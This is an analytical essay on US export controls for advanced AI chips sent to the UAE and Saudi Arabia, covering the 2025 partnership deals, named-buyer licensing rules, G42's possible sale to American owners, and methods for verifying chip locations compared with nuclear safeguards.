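Microsoft says that under licences from the Biden administration it built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the UAE. The number of physical chips was lower because some were newer H100s and H200s, each of which counts as more than one A100.

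### The agreements of 2025

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The Microsoft deal had lacked such an agreement between states. The official text, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), is four short paragraphs long. In it, the United States promises to "facilitate" cooperation, including a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi that meets "robust US security standards". The data centre would be the first part of a five-gigawatt campus. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The text does not specify the number of chips or the security standards.

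Officials described other terms in statements around the same time. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, and American companies would help to operate it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went further, saying that American companies would run the data centres and offer "American-managed cloud services throughout the region". Only approved cloud providers and American "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, would be able to use the computing power. The two governments would also tighten customer checks, and the UAE committed to "stringent measures" against diversion.

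Two weeks later, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) said that UAE organisations acquiring controlled American technology would have to work within a "Regulated Technology Environment". This comprises physical and electronic security rules, with regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight" by both governments. The ambassador compared it to the UAE's civil nuclear programme and its "strict safeguards". According to Fortune (2025), he has also called the chip arrangement a new "Gold Standard", the phrase the UAE used for its nuclear agreement in 2009. However, the chip standard is still defined mostly by the UAE's own description, whereas the nuclear promise is set out in a public article of the agreement that bans named types of plant.

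#### How many chips?

Unnamed sources told Reuters that the UAE could be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year (KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*), but neither government announced such a quota. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, estimated that the campus's full five gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips (The National, 2025). If both figures are right, filling the campus at 500,000 chips a year would take five years.

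#### Money for American data centres

The White House said the UAE also agreed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. This obligation is loose, because buying a small share of a project that would have gone ahead anyway might count as investing in it. The White House also announced that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones.

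The matching promise supports the UAE's larger pledge, made in March 2025, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Fortune puts the UAE's annual output at roughly $540 billion, so the pledge equals about a quarter of that output each year. That is a large sum, even for state investment funds that can draw on savings.

The UAE's funds expect to make money from the assets they will own through these investments, and the framework commits both governments to making it easier for the funds to invest in the United States. By contrast, the only benefit the UAE gets from a data centre audit is permission to keep buying chips.

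#### Saudi Arabia

The public terms for Saudi Arabia are less detailed. During Trump's visit to Riyadh in May 2025, the White House announced that the kingdom would invest $600 billion in the United States. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised this to almost $1 trillion when he visited Washington that November. The White House said that the two countries had signed a memorandum on AI that would give the kingdom access to leading American systems and protect American technology from "foreign influence". This presumably means China, though the announcement does not name it.

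The following day, 19 November, the two foreign ministers signed a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership". It covers the supply of advanced chips, the building of AI infrastructure, the development of applications and "high-value investments", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). The joint statement, as Arab News reports it, includes no volumes, no rules on who will operate the data centres and no terms on inspection.

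The White House announced the AI memorandum together with the completion of nuclear negotiations with Saudi Arabia, but only the nuclear agreement had to go to Congress. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that both Gulf partnerships lack formal governance and oversight, and warns that without them the projects could become "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

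### From announcement to delivery

Exporters still had to apply for licences after the agreements of May 2025, which did not themselves authorise any chip shipments. The administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule just before Trump's visit, but older rules from the Biden years also required approval for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

Approvals came slowly, which AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* attributes to China's role in the region and to resistance within the US government. According to Just Security, the State Department hinted that it still had concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, and members of Congress repeated American intelligence agencies' warnings about the country's relationship with China. The Commerce Department was meanwhile pressing for the promised investments. The US and the UAE had agreed to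 set up a working group within 30 days to oversee progress. The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026) reports that it first met on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement.

Microsoft received approval before the other buyers. In September 2025 it obtained licences to send the UAE Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Microsoft says the licences came with "updated and stringent technology safeguards" but does not list them. Smith told Reuters that the chips would go into Microsoft's own data centres (*Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*, Middle East Online). Approvals for other American customers in the UAE were reported in October, when G42 was still waiting for its own.

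Starting with American operators was the cautious choice, because American courts and regulators have authority over Microsoft wherever its machines are, and the company had already built a compliance system for the 2024 licence. The UAE would get more computing power on its soil, while an American company would decide who could use it.

Microsoft's licence gave the UAE only part of what it wanted. A government that rents computing power depends on the owner's terms, and the owner can end the service. According to AGSI, Gulf governments' main concerns include getting chips for their own national companies. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, Smith presented the licence as an opening for those companies too.

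#### The approvals of November 2025

On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. This was far more computing power than Microsoft's 60,400 A100 equivalents, because one GB300 is equivalent to many A100s.

The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that it announced the sale before settling all the details. G42 (2025) said the next day that its Regulated Technology Environment would govern the use of the chips and that this framework had been approved under the department's guidelines. If so, G42 wrote many of the rules it has to follow, and the department approved them.

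The approved quantities were large for a single licence but small compared with the buyers' plans. The Middle East Institute estimates that one gigawatt takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would supply 70 megawatts. Just Security estimates that 35,000 would supply 100 megawatts. The ambassador had said that the Abu Dhabi campus would have 200 megawatts in 2026, so G42's approval covered between a third and a half of that year's plan. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had publicised a figure of 600,000 over three years.

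AGSI suggests that the United States may have kept the numbers low to preserve its leverage, although there may be a longer, private schedule. Small batches would help with enforcement, because a company that needs another 35,000 chips next year has a strong reason to safeguard the ones it already has.

In February 2026 G42 went further and announced a framework for tracking how its chips are used. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a House committee that it could be a model for using cryptographic tracking and checks on end users "on a voluntary basis" (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*, 2026). At the working group's meeting a month later, the United States promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" (Bloomberg Law, *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).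 Perhaps nobody ordered G42 to make the offer, but it was asking for more chips at the time and knew what the seller wanted.

By July 2026, Humain had received at least some of its chips and G42 only a "first batch". That month, a rule freed G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE from needing licences (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*). The rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needed them.

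### The terms, as far as anyone outside can tell

The table sorts the terms by what they control. "Published" marks terms that a government or one of the companies has stated openly, and "Press" marks those that come from journalists' sources or interviews. The middle column combines the May 2025 framework with G42's November 2025 licence, both of which predate the July 2026 rule.

| Type of term | Microsoft and G42, 2024 | UAE and G42, 2025 | Saudi Arabia and Humain, 2025 |
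|---|---|---|---|
| Location | **Press:** the chips go to a facility that Microsoft operates | **Published:** a campus in Abu Dhabi. **Undisclosed:** whether G42's chips must stay at named sites | **Undisclosed** |
| Users | **Published:** customer checks. **Press:** no access or model training for people from embargoed countries | **Published:** American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers only, with customer checks | **Undisclosed** |
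| Equipment | **Published:** G42 moves its main systems to Azure. **Press:** it removes Huawei hardware | **Published:** physical and cybersecurity rules for controlled American technology. **Undisclosed:** any limits on G42's other equipment | **Undisclosed** |
| Reporting | **Published:** assurances to both governments. **Undisclosed:** what the companies report, and how often | **Published:** a duty to report. **Undisclosed:** its contents | **Published:** a duty to report. **Undisclosed:** its contents |
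| Inspection | **Published:** compliance based on auditing standards. **Undisclosed:** any right of entry for US officials | **Published:** regular audits, third-party validation, oversight by both governments. **Undisclosed:** who audits, and any right of entry | **Published:** BIS monitors compliance. **Undisclosed:** how |
| Investment | **Published:** Microsoft puts $1.5 billion into G42 | **Published:** the UAE helps fund American data centres at least as large as its own, within a $1.4 trillion pledge | **Published:** almost $1 trillion in the United States, with no stated link to the chips |

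Washington has publicised the financial terms more precisely than any others. Investment pledges are easier for both sides to celebrate than a duty to hand over customer records. They make good announcements for an American president, and a Gulf government can present them as a sign of its importance.

The column for Humain is nearly empty, but this may be because Humain and the Saudi government said less, not because the terms were light. The UAE column may also make the arrangements look better than they were, since G42 has had years of suspicion to overcome and a strong reason to advertise its precautions.

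### Judging terms that are secret

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A public description of a data centre's guards and locks would help a thief, and American law generally keeps individual licence applications confidential. But BIS published its conditions for selling H200-class chips to China, and the 123 agreements are public, so the United States could publish at least an outline of what it asks of its Gulf partners.

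Without that outline, outsiders can't tell whether the terms fit the danger. "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" could mean a quarterly customer list, which most cloud companies could produce easily. It could also mean that American officials read G42's activity logs in real time, which would let a foreign government watch the daily business of a company close to the UAE's rulers. The same person might well find the first too lax and the second too intrusive.

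Secrecy also makes it impossible to compare the deals. G42 and Humain were approved for the same number of chips on the same day, with conditions described in the same words, but their obligations may differ. In its nuclear agreement, the UAE obtained a promise of terms no less favourable than its neighbours', and it can hold the United States to that promise because the Saudi text is public. A similar promise on chips would be much harder to enforce while the terms are secret.

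The recipient knows the terms of its licence but may not know what will earn it the next one. In 2024 Smith described the process for approving transfers under the G42 deal as "informal", and said "one knows pretty clearly" whether the then commerce secretary approved. A company that can't work out from a published rule when it has done enough has reason to keep offering more.

Delays also hurt chip buyers. The Middle East Institute complains of a "regulatory fog" between approval and delivery, and points out that a new generation soon overtakes AI chips. A chip that arrives a year late may have lost much of its value, while a reactor delayed that long can still run for decades. The supplier can therefore pressure a chip buyer just by delaying, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a slow review is careful or a bargaining tactic.

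Just Security objects that the July 2026 rule removed the limits on remote access from China, because those limits were in the licences. That is a serious loss if the limits were strict and G42 was keeping to them. But the licences are still secret, so here too neither the critics nor the administration's defenders can show how much protection the licences gave.

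## Standing approval for named buyers, and its price

A licence covers one deal, so a company that wants a second batch of chips has to apply again. A supplier can instead approve the buyer by putting a company, site or government on a list, which lets exporters ship controlled goods to it without applying for each sale. The buyer avoids repeated waits but has more to lose, because removal from the list affects every later purchase. The United States has written three schemes of this kind for AI chips since 2024. Under the original version, a data centre had to open its records and premises to inspection to get on the list. The version now in force for the UAE listed two Emirati companies immediately and gave them nine months to become American companies.

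### How a data centre could earn approval

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long kept a list of "validated end users", foreign companies that could receive certain goods without individual licences. On 30 September 2024 it opened the list to data centres and promised to review candidates against "detailed and verifiable criteria" (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). Any data centre could apply unless it was in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's summary, *new data center validated end user authorization* (2024).

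An operator in Nairobi, for example, would have applied to a committee that includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments. The committee would examine its record under US export controls, its staff training and its ability to keep to the terms, according to *Data Center Validated End User Program* in the trade newsletter WTTL. The operator would also have had to let US officials review its site. If the committee approved, BIS would add the operator to the export regulations by name and address, with a list of the goods it could receive. Exporters could then ship those goods to that address without a licence, but not to the operator's other sites until BIS added them.

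Once approved, the data centre had to report to BIS twice a year, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). It had to list the chips it had received, with dates and the names of those who took delivery, and describe how it was using its computing power. Nuclear safeguards also rely on inventories, but the data centre's inspectors would work for the supplier's government.

The Nairobi operator would also have needed help from the Kenyan government. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the programme "may include" assurances from the host state, but WTTL told interested companies that their governments would have to approach the Commerce and State departments. A well-run data centre could therefore fail to win approval because its government was on poor terms with Washington. That is hard on the company but not unreasonable, since American officials can't review a building in Nairobi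 if the Kenyan authorities object.

### A worldwide scheme that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made approved status part of a worldwide system that sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few limits. Countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, could buy almost none. Every other country, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced a cap on the computing power it could import.

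Approved companies could exceed these caps. The US Census Bureau, which runs the export filing system, created codes for two new statuses, described in its notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025). "Universal" status let a data centre operator use a single authorisation for sites worldwide. Only companies headquartered in the top tier could hold it, and they had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. A company from the middle tier could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time and had its own ceiling. Holders of either status had to meet American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting.

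A company's nationality thus limited the status it could earn through good conduct. G42 could have matched all of Microsoft's security measures and still not qualified for universal status. But the terms were public and applied to every company in the same tier, so a Gulf buyer could have read in advance what it had to do, which was not possible with the secret licences of 2025.

On 13 May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which industry and partner governments had protested against, and promised a replacement. Morgan Lewis, another law firm, reports in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to write one. Until BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule that November, Morrison Foerster notes, it was unclear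 which parts still applied, because some of them had merely restated older guidance. BIS never enforced the tiers, so nobody knows whether companies would have accepted the security terms to escape the caps, or whether BIS could have verified compliance.

### The UAE rule, name by name

The BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 applies only to the UAE, which it moved into a favoured group that also includes the NATO countries. Freifeld points out that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, which include the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

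A recipient in the UAE can now import AI chips without a licence only if BIS has approved it by name, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Some press reports misread the rule as letting anyone in the UAE do so. The table follows the Federal Register text.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras | End date |
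|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Mostly no individual licence, subject to conditions | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Same as above | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence | Ordinary rules | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| MGX, an Emirati AI investment company | Licence, which BIS intends to "favorably review" | Ordinary rules | Not applicable |
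| Everyone else, including government contractors and other state-owned companies | Licence | Ordinary rules | Not applicable |

A shipment is exempt from licensing only if the company taking delivery and every end user are on the list. The exporter needs no licence if G42 buys servers for its own data centre, but does need one if G42 is buying them for an Abu Dhabi bank to install. A bank that only rents computing time from G42 probably doesn't count as an end user, because the export regulations define an end user as someone who receives the goods.

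The Emirati armed forces are a surprising entry because they may buy chips better than the H200 class with no licence and no end date, while exporters who sell H200-class chips to China must certify that the chips are not for military use. The rules differ because the United States treats China as a rival and the UAE as a defence partner. Even so, the most secure approval goes to the buyer whose use of the chips outsiders are least likely to see.

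Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must notify the applicant within five more days. These deadlines improve on the months of silence that Gulf buyers complained about in 2025. The process leaves out the Defense and Energy departments, which had seats on the committee that ran the 2024 programme. BIS will judge applicants on US national security and foreign policy interests, including their capacity to comply and their track record.

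The published text requires no inventories, half-yearly reports or site reviews from companies that buy AI chips this way. G42 may well continue its monitoring because it wants another approval by April, and the two governments may have private understandings. But the 2026 rule keeps almost none of the 2024 programme's public duties, and approval depends instead on who the buyer is.

BIS estimates that the changes will spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, saving them $950 in paperwork. Avoiding disputes among officials is probably a larger saving. Officials had fought over G42's earlier licences because the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new regime does not allow for that debate.

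Approving buyers by name also invites questions about how they were chosen. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. When Democrats raised the purchase at a hearing in February, Jacob Helberg of the State Department replied that the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway, so the UAE had gained nothing it could not have had otherwise. No one involved has been found to have acted improperly. But the government can do little to dispel the suspicion when it publishes neither its assessment of a company nor the terms they have agreed.

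### Becoming an American company

According to the rule's preamble, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again. The rule doesn't define that phrase, as Morgan Lewis notes, and its binding text doesn't contain it. That text provides only that the approval expires on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". BIS could therefore renew the approval even if G42 changed nothing or, on a strict reading, let it lapse even if G42 moved its headquarters to Delaware.

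BIS's other chip rules usually classify a company by where it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. If the same test applies here, opening an American subsidiary would not be enough while the parent stayed in Abu Dhabi. The simplest route would be to sell a controlling stake in G42 to one of the eight American companies on the list. Their approval extends to their subsidiaries, so G42 would presumably qualify at once.

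Five days after the rule took effect, The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). On 4 September Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new entity in the United States. The executives had made no final decisions, and G42 declined to discuss confidential talks. These details come from TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report.

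G42 can stay Emirati and apply again, which makes the rule a little less strict than Bloomberg's account, in which G42 must change its corporate structure to keep its access. But a company planning a five-gigawatt campus can't easily raise money when BIS might refuse its application, so the deadline pressures G42 to sell even though nobody has ordered a sale.

G42 first tried to win chips on security alone, telling Washington in October 2025 that its precautions were good enough for it to own the chips itself. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* observed that the company had "little room to maneuver", because its protocols already met industry standards and it had few upgrades left to advertise. In February 2026 it advertised a new one, a chip-tracking framework, which The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026) presents as a way to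 reassure Washington. Once a buyer has offered every check it can think of, it can offer only more basic things, such as control of the company.

### Does an owner make inspectors unnecessary?

TNW argues that ownership is "a far deeper intervention" than rules about where chips may go. That seems right. An inspector finds out what happened and reports it, but a majority owner can appoint the managers, turn away a customer and read the records whenever it likes. An American owner also brings the company within easier reach of American courts and prosecutors, who could act against the parent without help from the authorities in Abu Dhabi.

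The concession would also be hard to undo, because buying back a majority of G42 would need a willing seller. Monitoring would be easier to end, since G42 could switch off the software if relations soured, or the United States could stop asking for it if they improved. In 2009 the UAE gave up enrichment before it had built any plants, but here it would give up control of its leading AI company, whose chairman is the president's brother and national security adviser. The Emirati shareholders would, however, be paid for their stake, whereas a recipient isn't paid for accepting an inspection.

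However, American ownership does not show where the chips are. An American owner would profit from renting them to a Chinese customer just as an Emirati one would, and its staff could be just as careless. The Biden administration seems to have taken this view, since its 2024 licence for a data centre that Microsoft itself operated limited who could enter and whose models it could train. The July rule drops the licence requirement for American owners and so substitutes ownership for inspection, although ownership does more to make companies follow the rules than to show whether they have.

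TNW overstates the buyer's security when it says ownership "converts a licence into a property right" and so is the only arrangement that never needs renewing. BIS created the list by regulation, without a public comment period, and could remove an American company the same way. The protection an American owner offers is political, in that Washington would find it harder to cut off Microsoft than G42.

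### Five more countries, and a limit on remote access

The rule of 19 November 2026 extended this preference for American companies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from the new licences, provided exporters file reports. A Malaysian operator now has to wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same country does not, so it has much the same reason as G42 to look for an American parent.

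The limits on remote access follow a different logic, because they apply whoever owns the data centre. For computing power supplied to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit works out as:

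12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

The remote access limit applies to G42 even though G42 is on the list, because the July rule did not lift restrictions on what a buyer does with its chips. G42 would need a licence to rent the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, and so would Microsoft. The November rule therefore restores some of what Just Security said the July rule had given up, though Chinese customers can still rent smaller amounts. It also undercuts the idea that American ownership is sufficient protection, because BIS evidently wanted a check on American operators too.

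The rule also puts pressure on governments. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department promises to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements for chips or lowering a country's standing in the US export control system. It could also blacklist the people and companies involved.

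Under the 2024 programme, a host government gave assurances so that a data centre on its territory could receive a benefit, but a government can now face penalties without having promised anything. Import restrictions could also hurt exporters of furniture or rubber who do not trade in chips. The department has a reason for going this far, since customs officers and police in Kuala Lumpur can stop smuggling that American officials only hear about later. But a government with weak enforcement might struggle to show that it had missed evasion rather than tolerated it.

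### Saudi Arabia without a list

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the July rule and is still in a country group for which AI chips require a licence. American companies are not exempt there either. Amazon can bring chips freely into Abu Dhabi because of the UAE list and into Malaysia because it is American, but apparently it needs a licence to bring them into Riyadh.

That leaves the Saudis with less access but no deadline for changing who owns Humain. Refusal won them easier nuclear terms than the UAE's, but it has worked less well for chips. This may be because the best chips come from American companies, while Saudi Arabia could also buy reactors from builders in four other countries.

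Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if the United States offers similar treatment to other Gulf states. The rule gives government agencies open-ended approval but excludes state-owned companies unless BIS lists them separately. On the same terms, the Saudi defence ministry could buy chips indefinitely, but Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, would have to get a separate listing, find an American owner or keep applying for approval.

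## How suppliers check that the terms are kept

The United States has had weaker rights than the IAEA to see its own nuclear material abroad, and for years it could not say where most of that material was.

### Counting fuel at a reactor

Each reactor at Barakah holds 241 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods more than four metres long. Every assembly has its own number, so inspectors can count the fuel instead of weighing it. They make their main visit when the operator opens the reactor to refuel, about every 18 months, and check the assemblies against the plant's records and the government's reports to the IAEA. Used assemblies are kept in a pond of water, where they give off a faint blue glow that a dummy would lack.

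The cameras that watch the fuel between inspectors' visits sit in containers that show any tampering. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes this and suggests similar methods for data centres. A used fuel assembly contains roughly four kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so two missing assemblies would hold about enough to make one. They would be hard to smuggle out, though, because used fuel is dangerously radioactive and has to travel in a heavy shielded cask.

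Avellar and Grunewald note that the agency stopped relying so heavily on routine visits to declared plants after it missed Iraq's secret programme. It now uses a wider range of information about each country to decide where to look.

The United States makes physical security, such as the guards and fences around the fuel, a condition of supply. IAEA safeguards do not cover it, so American officials have to check it themselves.

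### American uranium abroad

The United States had not kept close track of the nuclear material it supplied, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), an audit covering the 27 nuclear cooperation agreements of the time. The agreements generally oblige partners to report their inventories on request, but GAO found that American agencies had not systematically asked. In 1993, after Congress demanded an account, the agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium abroad, or less than 7 percent. Much of the rest was probably where it should have been, but the agencies did not have the records to show it.

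American teams also visit foreign sites to check their security. The agreements give them no right of entry, so they can go only when the partner country allows it. They made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, and GAO reports that the sites met the IAEA's security guidelines only about half the time. The teams had also missed their goal of visiting, at least once every five years, each country that held the most dangerous quantities of American nuclear material.

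By 2017 the agencies had acted on some of the audit's recommendations. In 2013 the Energy Department completed an initial inventory of American highly enriched uranium abroad. It later began a similar inventory of plutonium, which it expected to take years. It also adopted a formal method for deciding which sites to visit first. In 2014 it reported that teams had visited all the sites with the most dangerous quantities "to the extent practicable given access concerns".

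In September 2015, GAO found that American teams had gone more than 20 years without making a security visit to 11 foreign sites holding over 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015, *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material*). The Energy Department blamed technical concerns and "political challenges", including access to key sites.

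The agencies did not set up a single official database or obtain yearly figures for each facility. The State Department also did not seek a right of entry in new agreements, and told GAO in 2015 that it did not believe partners would accept one. GAO had itself cautioned that a partner that had to admit American inspectors might ask to send its own to American sites.

The United States could get partners to accept a veto over reprocessing but did not think they would accept visits from its own officials. The same countries admit IAEA inspectors. A government can presumably defend those inspections more easily at home because they come from a neutral agency that it helps to run, and because many other countries accept them too. The IAEA therefore gets better access, but its inspectors check for diversion, not everything the supplier cares about.

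### Who checks the chips

Chips have no equivalent of the IAEA. BIS writes the rules, grants the licences and checks that recipients keep to them. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. Together with other American officials, they made more than a thousand end-use checks a year, but these covered all controlled goods, not just chips.

Congress gave the bureau $191 million for fiscal 2024, and the Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap, and they also blame the bureau's outdated technology. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that too few staff and a licensing bottleneck could also slow chip exports to buyers.

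Checking where AI chips end up is a large task. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a CSET researcher, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from the schemes that investigators happened to discover.

An inspector has a harder job at a data centre than at a reactor. IAEA inspectors arrive with a list of what should be there. BIS has export filings, which show what exporters have shipped but not what a particular building should contain today. Its ordinary rules do not require data centres to keep an inventory of their chips, though the 2024 scheme for approved data centres did. Without an inventory, an inspector may notice that a hall is far too small for the chips its owner bought, but will probably not notice that a few hundred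 are missing.

A 2026 US indictment alleges that people smuggling servers to China deceived the inspectors during one such inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify the identity of the staff who show them around, check that the equipment works, and examine serial-number labels for tampering.

A supplier can also check in ways that a neutral agency could not. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Secret tracking is law enforcement rather than a condition of supply, because a recipient cannot agree to a check it does not know about.

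### Ten methods and their ratings

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could be in use within about a year. Their ratings are their own judgement rather than test results. "High" means even a state-backed buyer would find the method hard to evade, while "low" means a cheat with moderate resources could defeat it alone.

| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
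| Export documents | Traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Not invasive |
| Site visits | Counts chips and reads serial numbers in person | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Watches through secure cameras fixed in the data centre | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Guided video tour | Tells staff with a camera where to go and what to open | Medium | Relatively invasive |
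| Random return requests | Asks for particular chips at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location by signal delay | Times a chip's replies to trusted servers | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Looks into a buyer's owners, directors and plans | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Reviews whether exporters did those checks properly | Medium | Not invasive |
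| Line-of-business checks | Compares the declared use with the customer's actual business | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing use | Adds up the computing that a cloud company supplied to each customer | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Documents rate poorly as a check because people can forge them, and because a chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Video is cheaper than a visit, but a cheat could show the inspector AI-generated footage. Inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as holding up a code they have just received.

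Return requests are a newer idea. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Suppose a data centre owns 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 500 of them, or 5 percent. Each request then has a 95 percent chance of naming a chip that is still there. The chance that 60 requests all miss the sold chips is:

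0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

Sixty requests would therefore expose the sale about 95 times in 100. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the data centre with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, so 60 requests would more than double the work. Sixty requests would also be enough to detect a 5 percent loss at a data centre with 100,000 chips, where they would add only about 13 percent to the 450 chips replaced each year, so the burden falls mainly on smaller operators.

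CSET's researchers are less impressed with mail-in inspections, their term for returning chips. They judge methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and signal delay met all four tests. Mail-in inspections fell short on security. One weakness is that a cheat could move the label from a missing chip to another one. The embassy could guard against this by powering up the chip and checking its built-in cryptographic identity, but it would need equipment and trained staff.

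### What a ten-millisecond reply shows

A modern AI chip holds a secret key with which it can sign messages. To locate the chip, a trusted server at a known place sends it a message and times the signed reply. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, which limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip isn't there. But the 1,000-kilometre circle around the server includes Qatar, Riyadh and much of southern Iran as well as the UAE. A reply within 2 milliseconds would reduce the radius to 200 kilometres, which would exclude the Iranian mainland.

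A quick reply can show that a chip is not in China, but a slow one only gives officials a reason to ask questions. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be 4,000 kilometres away, far enough to be in western China. But a chip in Abu Dhabi could take just as long if its traffic followed a roundabout route.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a cheat could use private fibre or other fast links to make a distant chip look closer. This would fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays. The strict limit above would still hold for glass fibre, but radio signals travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond and would stretch the circle to 1,500 kilometres. A cheat who controlled the trusted server could falsify the timings. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who steals the chip's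 key can answer in its place. These weaknesses make "high" seem a generous rating against a state-backed buyer.

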